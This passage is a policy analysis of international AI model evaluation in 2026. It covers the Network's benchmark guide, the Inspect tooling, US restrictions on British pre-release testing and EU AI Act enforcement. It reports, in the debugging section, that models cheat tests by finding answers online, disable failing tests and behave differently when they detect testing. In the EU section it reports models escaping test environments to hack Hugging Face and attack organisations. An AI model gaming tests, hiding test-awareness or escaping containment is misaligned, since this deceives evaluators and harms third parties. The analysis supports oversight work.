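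The members also published five questions they had not settled. Should testers start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, known as a risk model? What should they do first when time and money are short? Which details should they keep secret? How flexible should a report template be? How should they test a whole AI product, rather than the model inside it?

### A science test, step by step

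*Best Practice*, the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that software grades automatically, often with another AI model as the judge. The network's members wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. For example, a testing company might want to compare how well two models answer graduate-level science questions.

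The company first writes down why it is running the test, what it means by graduate-level science and which subjects it will leave out. Then it surveys the public benchmarks and reads some of their questions. A benchmark is "saturated" if all the best models score nearly full marks, which makes it useless for telling them apart. It is "contaminated" if its answers have leaked into the models' training data, which makes the scores too high. The company should also look for a human baseline, because a score of 10 per cent could be poor or impressive depending on how experts do.

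The next step is the protocol, which sets out the questions, prompts, settings and scoring. If an AI model grades the answers, people should also grade a representative sample and compare the results. The joint exercises had shown how lenient AI graders can be. The members also warn that automatic grading can push testers towards whatever is easy to score by machine.

The company then works on elicitation. The guide recommends dividing the questions into three groups that do not overlap: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the score the company reports. The guide describes tuning and reporting on the same questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

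Suppose the company tries ten equally good prompts on the same questions, and luck typically moves each score by 3 points, independently of the others. The best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average (1.54 × 3, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution). The company can remove this error by testing the chosen prompt on new questions and reporting that score.

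The split makes the final score less precise, though. If the benchmark has 200 questions and the company keeps 50 for the final score, the standard error for a model that gets 70 per cent right doubles from about 3.2 points to 6.5. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. For a small benchmark, the company might do better to tune less and keep more questions for the final score.

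Before the full run, the tester should try a small one to catch errors. The tester should keep complete logs and record the model's version, the settings and the provider that hosts the model. The same model can have different abilities on different providers, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal such differences.

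The last step is debugging, though in practice it continues throughout. Models sometimes cheat, for example by searching for a benchmark's answers online or switching off a software test that they fail. They may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and they do not always mention it. Testers therefore need to read transcripts, with help from software when there are too many to read by hand.

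### The same grading, but not always the same prompt

The guide distinguishes two kinds of comparability. Grading should always be comparable, with the same grader applying the same criteria to both models' answers. Otherwise, a gap between their scores might only reflect stricter grading.

Whether the prompts and settings should also be identical depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how a particular prompt works with different models should use the same prompt for all of them. If it wants to know what each model can do, it should look for a prompt that suits each one.

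Under this rule, both the American and the British scores in the 2024 reading test were legitimate. But the rule also allows unfair comparisons. A team that spends a week on one model's prompts and an hour on another's can produce a ranking that mostly reflects how much effort it put into each. The guide calls for a record of every change and its effect, so a reader could discover the imbalance, but it does not require equal effort.

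The tester also chooses the number of attempts, so two teams could follow the guide, document their choices, and still report very different success rates for the same model. The guide makes such differences easier to explain but does not remove them. It also gives no instructions for translating tests or running them in several languages, although languages were on the February list and the joint exercises had exposed large problems with them.

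### Sensible order or a limit to agreement?

The guide's authors put several kinds of evaluation outside its scope:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards, including red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers;
- tests of agents, for which they refer readers to other publications;
- tests of a model's tendencies, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search;
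- assessments that need experts in a specialised field.

The guide also leaves out how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret results. It has no pass mark, no way to accredit evaluators and no promise to accept anyone's findings. Of the four things that governments can agree on, it covers only part of one, the method. At least one member, Canada, is pursuing certification nationally. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, from its industry department, ISED, mentions a Trusted AI Certification that the government is developing.

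Automated tests are a practical place to begin because they are relatively cheap and the members expect new evaluators to start with them. Agents are harder to test, as the 2025 exercise showed. The guide says the missing areas may be covered later, and AISI reported after the July meeting in Seoul that agents would receive particular attention next.

A less favourable reading is that the governments agreed on tests whose results had little effect on decisions. A score on science questions seldom settles whether a model is too dangerous to release. That decision depends more on whether attackers can get past the safeguards, what the model does when it has tools, and how much it helps a novice to cause harm. Governments with different laws and industries have more reason to disagree about these questions, and about what to do after a bad result.

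The sequencing explanation works well for agents, because the members had already tested agents together and plan to return to the subject. It works less well for the interpretation of results, because the members already had material to start from. Two of the February principles concern reporting, and an American draft that the members relied on has a part on analysing and reporting results. The members may have wanted a short document, and no public record of the drafting shows whether anyone objected.

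Pairs of members do some of the more sensitive work. UK AISI lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. If the two institutes act on similar reasoning, guidance for all ten members will tend to be limited to what the most cautious member will share. A future guide to safeguard testing or to interpretation would be evidence against this view.

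### An American draft as the base

CAISI had published draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's list of principles. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as voluntary and invites comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's guide covers the first two, under nearly the same headings. It also takes its three principles for designing a protocol (comparability, realistic conditions and cost control) from the American draft, and repeatedly refers readers to it for details.

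NIST says the preliminary consensus from San Diego "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". This fits Mattli and Büthe's finding that moving early is an advantage, although America's influence in the AI industry might have won support for its draft even if it had come later.

Other members influenced the guide too. Britain, as coordinator, had agreed to lead the writing. The guide uses AISI's usual term, "capability elicitation", where the American draft has "performance optimisation", and it draws on AISI's advice for splitting the questions. It also cites a Singaporean starter kit for testing AI applications.

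Borrowing from the unfinished American text saved the members work. But their guide still cited the initial public draft in July, so later American changes could make the two documents inconsistent. Both also focus on capabilities. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough. A model that usually answers correctly may still be unsuitable for a hospital if nobody can predict when it will fail.

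NIST has since drafted a framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The Network's guide does not cover that subject, and if the members take it up, they will again have an American text available before they start.

### What members wrote on the open questions

Individual institutes took up the February questions in papers of their own, so the answers are not joint positions.

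The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing the finished product with the same tools, filters and memory that its users get, but isolated from live systems. This is because a product can fail differently from the model it is built on. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund.

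It offers two ways to set a threshold when no universal one exists. Evaluators can name failures they will not tolerate however well the product does otherwise, or compare the product with an earlier version, a similar product or a human. Both are sensible for a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot, but they are less useful to a foreign government, because a threshold that depends on one company's product and customers may not suit another's. The institute lists how to compare results as an unsolved problem.

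Canada handled the question of secrecy. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer.

The paper says evaluators should withhold three kinds of material: dangerous content, such as questions about making weapons; techniques for getting past safeguards; and test questions that developers could use for training. It distinguishes among three audiences: the public, trusted bodies (such as the Network's members), and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. A government institute could therefore check a test that the public cannot see. But the paper does not oblige any institute to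 share its tests, and it does not say how many questions to hold back. It recommends keeping report templates flexible, since rigid ones could encourage developers to game them.

According to AISI's summary, France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to set priorities by asking who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change the next step. It also advises them to begin with light tests and go deeper only if those reveal something. Officials at the EU's AI Office had co-written a paper in *Science* on the same problem of how to learn about risks without excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The July guide cites that paper but still treats what evaluators with few resources should prioritize as an open question.

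### Standardising through free software

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024, more than two years before the Network finished its guide. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* said Inspect would allow a consistent approach around the world. Allaire (2024), who created Inspect, likewise described it in *Case Study* as shared infrastructure for governments, researchers and developers.

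Inspect sends tasks to a model, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Each includes the tasks and working code for running and scoring them. Sharing this code could have prevented part of the disagreement over maths scores in 2024. Governments can use the software without signing anything, even if they are outside the Network.

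Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains the decision. Apollo had found it painful to convert tests for partners, and Inspect looked like a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Apollo expected to spend weeks converting its old tests and to have less control over the design, but it switched because it trusted AISI's developers and expected the benefits to grow as others joined. In the coordination game described earlier, Apollo was the player that gave way, and free features made up for some of what it lost.

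METR, another independent evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect, and UK AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect too. The clearest example of one government's work influencing another's is Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. An AISI employee quoted in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* says CAISI, the American institute, based its version on the one in Inspect Evals, a British-backed collection. Testers then used CAISI's version in the 2025 joint exercise, which brought the code to several governments.

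This is good evidence that Inspect has important users, but it comes mainly from AISI and from people who like the software. It does not show what share of the world's evaluations run on Inspect. The July guide also recommends Moonshot, a Singaporean alternative. Two teams that use Inspect can still choose different prompts, token limits and numbers of attempts, so sharing a tool standardises testing less than sharing a method would.

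Shared code can also spread mistakes, much as recognition did with the Infineon chips. Arcadia Impact, which maintains Inspect Evals, collected complaints from users at AISI and CAISI in September 2025. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed silently because of badly configured tools. Users who did not trust the code ran their own checks, which duplicated work that sharing was supposed to save.

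At the time, Arcadia's contract with AISI paid for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, and Arcadia got the $50,000 it requested from private donors to keep going through November. Paying a few more engineers to check this code would probably be one of the cheapest improvements available to ten governments that want comparable tests.

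## Access to unreleased models: Britain and the United States in 2026

An institute needs access to a model before it can apply the Network's guide or run AISI's software. The joint exercises of 2024 and 2025 largely avoided this problem by using models that anyone could download. But the leading American models are closed, and outsiders need the developer's permission to use them before release. In September 2026 AISI did not have access to one of the newest models, and the White House asked two developers to hold back others until American agencies had tested them.

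### Access by agreement

Governments first got early access through voluntary arrangements. Leading developers have let AISI test models before release, and in August 2024 its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. Later in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. CAISI made agreements with more developers in May 2026.

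Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's release, is more useful than later testing because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's early tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. They also note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on companies' goodwill, and only legislation could give it that power.

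The arrangement still worked in early June 2026. AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions cover AI models' cybersecurity capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

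The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consultative role. So CAISI, which helped write the Network's guidance, is not in charge of these tests, and other Network members cannot repeat them unless the United States shares classified material.

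The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask whether its model is likely to qualify, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

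A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model, and it does not mention foreign governments. It does not stop a developer from showing a new model to AISI, but it gives AISI no role in the process. If AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it comes after the American agencies.

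The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. The Congressional Research Service saw a risk that major developers would decline to take part. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, with agencies keeping the final decision. Certifiers in the CB Scheme and the Common Criteria arrangement already accept this kind of outside check from foreigners.

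### The June restriction

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for all customers.

The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. But an American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The directive relied on an export-control power that no one had used before to restrict access to an AI model, according to the *Office of the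 National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued the government for records.

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, before launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

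AISI had taken part in those tests, but its work did not bind the US government. The Network also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and the guide it published in July left out safeguard tests. Britain and the United States could therefore have examined the same jailbreak of the same model and disagreed about whether to withdraw the product.

The directive, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments' testers. On 15 June, at the G7 summit in Evian, France, representatives of several countries talked with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, about getting around the restriction by giving select "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said that the partners could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* in The Jerusalem Post. The restriction mattered to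 the allies because Anthropic had already given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their computer systems, and the European Union wanted to study the model.

The first partners to regain access were American. DW reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, which went to a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Protect Democracy says that neither the full list of partners nor the criteria for choosing them became public. A European bank or British institute seeking access therefore had no published criteria to meet.

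The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page that includes earlier notices, records that Mythos 5 went back to "a set of US organizations". In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

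That last condition makes it hard to treat the company's later cooperation as purely voluntary, because a developer that has just seen the government take its main product off the market will think carefully before refusing a request.

### A framework without a public text

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete. Officials would discuss it with companies the next day, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official gave no details of its contents. The framework itself was not classified, but an official said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it "to everyone", according to press reports that Protect Democracy cites.

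Protect Democracy requested the framework's text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Soon afterwards the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had not published the framework by early December 2026.

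Protect Democracy asked for the procedure, the terms of participation, and the criteria for deciding who gets access. A company or a foreign institute could use these to plan, and they would reveal little about how to attack anything. The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the classified benchmark, which Protect Democracy did not request. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and an attacker might use a detailed threshold to identify which models are worth stealing.

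The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been unable to see the framework in advance, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication in September. The secrecy affects shared standards more directly, because nobody can adopt or match a procedure they have not read. The United States could still show the text to allies in confidence, but there is no public record of whether it has.

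### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

By 9 September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

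AISI still had some access through the public model, Fable 5.1. TechSpot reported that Anthropic released it widely at the same time as Mythos 5.1 and that the two share the same underlying model. But Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science, and Mythos 5.1 has fewer of them. Testers with only the public version would find it harder to tell whether the model was unable to do a dangerous task or was refusing to.

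On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (both reports are summarised in Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and gave as a second reason "Because they're American companies".

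Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. The report does not mention AISI receiving any particular model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change a big win for Britain, whose government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

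Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so the gap for that model was at least 32 days, even if AISI received it as soon as the policy changed. The company replaces its models every few months, so this is a large part of the time a model is in use.

The public reports do not establish why the White House changed its mind. Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public. The administration was also becoming more willing to oversee developers in general. On 9 October its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. British lobbying, a wider change of policy, or both could plausibly explain the decision.

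### How good were the American reasons?

The security argument has some force. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender, and every additional group with access is another place it could leak from. If American agencies find a serious flaw in a widely used operating system, they may want it repaired before more people can discover it. Britain would benefit from the repair too, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

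This argument supports a short delay better than it supports leaving AISI out until every American check is complete. AISI is a government institute that had tested earlier models under similar conditions, and it could have found flaws that the Americans missed. While AISI waited, a number of American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1, so leaks could have come from them too. AISI was in effect waiting behind American companies as well as American agencies. The White House may have had reasons to trust those organisations more, but it did not publish them.

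In June, Anthropic reported that AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy applied to every new model. American agencies had also tested Fable 5, possibly first, in which case the official was right about the order of the tests. But Kelly's report that AISI had never before missed an Anthropic release suggests that the rule or its enforcement became stricter.

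The argument from nationality concerns authority rather than risk. The United States can regulate companies on its territory, and Britain could hardly object in principle, since it would expect the same right over its own. But a company's nationality does not make Americans the best people to test its model, or mean that they should test it first. The argument also fits badly with a shared testing system, in which each government accepts that foreign testers may know something useful about a domestic product. OSHA also protected its authority, but it still accepted foreign test reports.

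### Access, sequence and secrecy

Britain had three separate difficulties in 2026, and news reports often treated them as one.

| Difficulty | Example from 2026 | What would remove it | What mutual recognition could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: the institute cannot get the model | AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release | A legal power, or firm promises from the developer and its government | Let Britain use an American result instead of running its own test |
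| Sequence: the institute gets the model late | The White House wanted American agencies to finish first | Testing at the same time, or a time limit on the first review | Let AISI start from the American report and test only what is missing |
| Secrecy: the institute cannot see how others tested the model | The benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished | Publication, or disclosure in confidence | Very little until the governments share their methods |

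If AISI has to wait for the American review, the release may be delayed or AISI's tests cut short, depending on the schedule. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer plans to release a model 40 days after finishing it and that AISI needs 20 days for its tests. If AISI and the American agencies start together, both can finish in time. If the Americans take their full 30 days first, AISI would finish on day 50, so the developer must either delay the release by 10 days or leave AISI half the time it needs. AISI would finish on day 34 if the American review took 14 days, as some in the industry wanted, and on day 110 if it took the 90 days in the May draft.

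Mutual recognition would help most with this problem. If the American agencies gave AISI a report it could rely on, AISI could skip the hacking tests they had already run and use its 10 days on other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The developer would save time too. American agencies could also use AISI's results, although the White House's position in September made that unlikely.

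Recognition is a poorer answer to a lack of access, because Britain would receive a finding about the model but could not test the model itself. That may be enough when the two governments want to know the same thing, but AISI could not check a surprising result, try its own jailbreaks or test the model on software that matters mainly in Britain. The agreement would also have to commit American agencies to testing each important model and sharing what they find, since a duty to accept results is useless if Britain receives none.

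Parliament could give AISI the legal power it lacks, as the European Union has done for its own regulator. This would protect AISI well against a reluctant company, but less well against an American government determined to block access. A law requiring early access to models on sale in Britain would cover Fable 5.1, but it would be much harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. If the United States again banned access by foreign nationals, a developer could obey both governments only by withdrawing the model from Britain.

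Secrecy would be the hardest of the three to negotiate. The Common Criteria exception for classified information leaves a public test method in place. Under the American order the method itself is classified, so a similar exception would leave almost nothing to recognise. Britain and the United States already share intelligence, and they could share the benchmark under similar protections. Sharing it with all ten members of the Network would be much harder, because each additional government is another possible source of leaks.

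The two governments could start with less sensitive steps that would not require the NSA to reveal any test questions. They could agree on how long the first review may last, when AISI receives the model, and which parts of the American report it may see. The United States could also publish criteria for trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends for companies that want early access, and say whether allied institutes can qualify.

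## The European Union's binding rules for general-purpose models

The EU's member of the Network is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to an advanced model, keep it off the European market and fine its developer. None of the other nine institutes has these powers, and AISI has to rely on developers' goodwill. But EU law does not specify which tests a developer must run, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal case.

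### A duty to test

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An American company that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

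The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, reproduces the text of the main testing duty on its page *Article 55*. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

The standardised protocols did not exist when the law took effect. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require such evaluations, and that no standards existed to ensure their quality.

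A code of practice fills part of this gap. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led nine months of work on its safety and security chapter, and the Commission published the voluntary code in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

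### What the code asks of an evaluation

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets three scientific criteria:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The test needs enough questions, for example, and the answers must not have leaked into the model's training data.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
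- Reproducibility means that someone else who uses the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.

The Network's joint tests had problems with all three. Software misread some maths answers, agents tested in Farsi often seem to have passed only because they could not use their tools, and two teams calculated different pass rates for the same agent.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that could help testers meet the criteria. It covers benchmarks and also human uplift studies, which the Network left out of its July 2026 guide.

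The code is also stricter about elicitation than the Network's guide, which lets testers choose to measure a model's ordinary performance. The code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For example, if skilled hackers could give the model better tools or extra training, testers should do so too.

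Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what these evaluators should have access to, which can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. AISI had no such access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Benchmark scores are a weak test of similar safety, because two models can get the same score on a hacking benchmark and differ in how easily users can get around their safeguards. The second exemption could excuse many developers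 while qualified evaluators are scarce. The AI Office has been working with experts on European Commission requirements for who counts as qualified, which would be a first step towards agreeing on what makes a tester competent.

Like the Network's guide, the code does not fix the questions, the number of attempts or a pass mark, so results from two companies that comply may not be comparable. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

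### Who signed, and what they do elsewhere

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. A company that does not sign still has to obey the law and convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

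Developers usually test a model once and publish one set of results worldwide, so a test that satisfies the code also covers American and Japanese users. The Future of Life Institute has assessed eight developers, three of them Chinese, against the code. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, turned the code into a template for a company's safety framework, which sets the points during development when the company runs lighter or full evaluations.

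None of this shows that the code changed what developers do outside Europe. Several signatories were testing for dangerous capabilities and working with outside evaluators before the code existed. Better evidence would be a practice that a developer adopted after signing and then applied to a model it did not sell in Europe.

### Access, bans and fines

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how the European Commission conducts its own evaluations, which can go much deeper than the tests AISI runs by agreement. The Commission first issues a decision specifying the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers try.

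The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Developers may object to an expert, but only on grounds such as a lack of independence.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law. Before imposing a final penalty, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The American order that took Fable 5 off the market in June could do as much damage to a company, but the European procedure is public, so other governments can study and copy it.

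The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers often. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 outside experts also advises the office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

In November 2026, three non-profits and several politicians and researchers urged EU leaders to build more capacity to check developers' claims. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

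### The first two cases and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In a speech quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU, and what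 the companies had changed since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work, as the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

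For models that a developer later sells, the Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and that the developer's duties apply from then on (Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025)). On this reading, a company that ran a dangerous test without a proper risk assessment may have broken the law even though it had not yet released the model.

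The argument is harder to make for a model that is never sold. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. But the Act can treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it inside the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal use, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for it. The Act might therefore cover a model that OpenAI's engineers use every day to write code, but probably not one that exists only for an experiment.

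The Commission's case looks strongest where a company later released the model or already relied on it for ordinary work. If the companies won the wider argument, the EU could still demand test results for every model sold in Europe, but it could do little about how safely developers run those tests.

### Late standards for a different part of the law

A harmonised standard would give developers more certainty than the code does, because following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance and following the code does not. An authority that disagrees then has to show what is wrong. The presumption begins only after the Commission has checked the standard against the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and developers can rely on the code until one exists.

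CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are writing AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. But according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's work for the Act concerns high-risk systems. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. The table shows how differently the Act treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

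| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that ranks job applicants | The model behind a chatbot |
| When the main duties apply | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Detailed guidance | JTC 21's harmonised standards, once finished | The code of practice |
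| Who assesses the product before sale | The company itself or an outside assessment body | The developer, with outside evaluators under the code |
| Role for foreign assessment bodies under Article 39 | Yes, if their country has an agreement with the EU | None |

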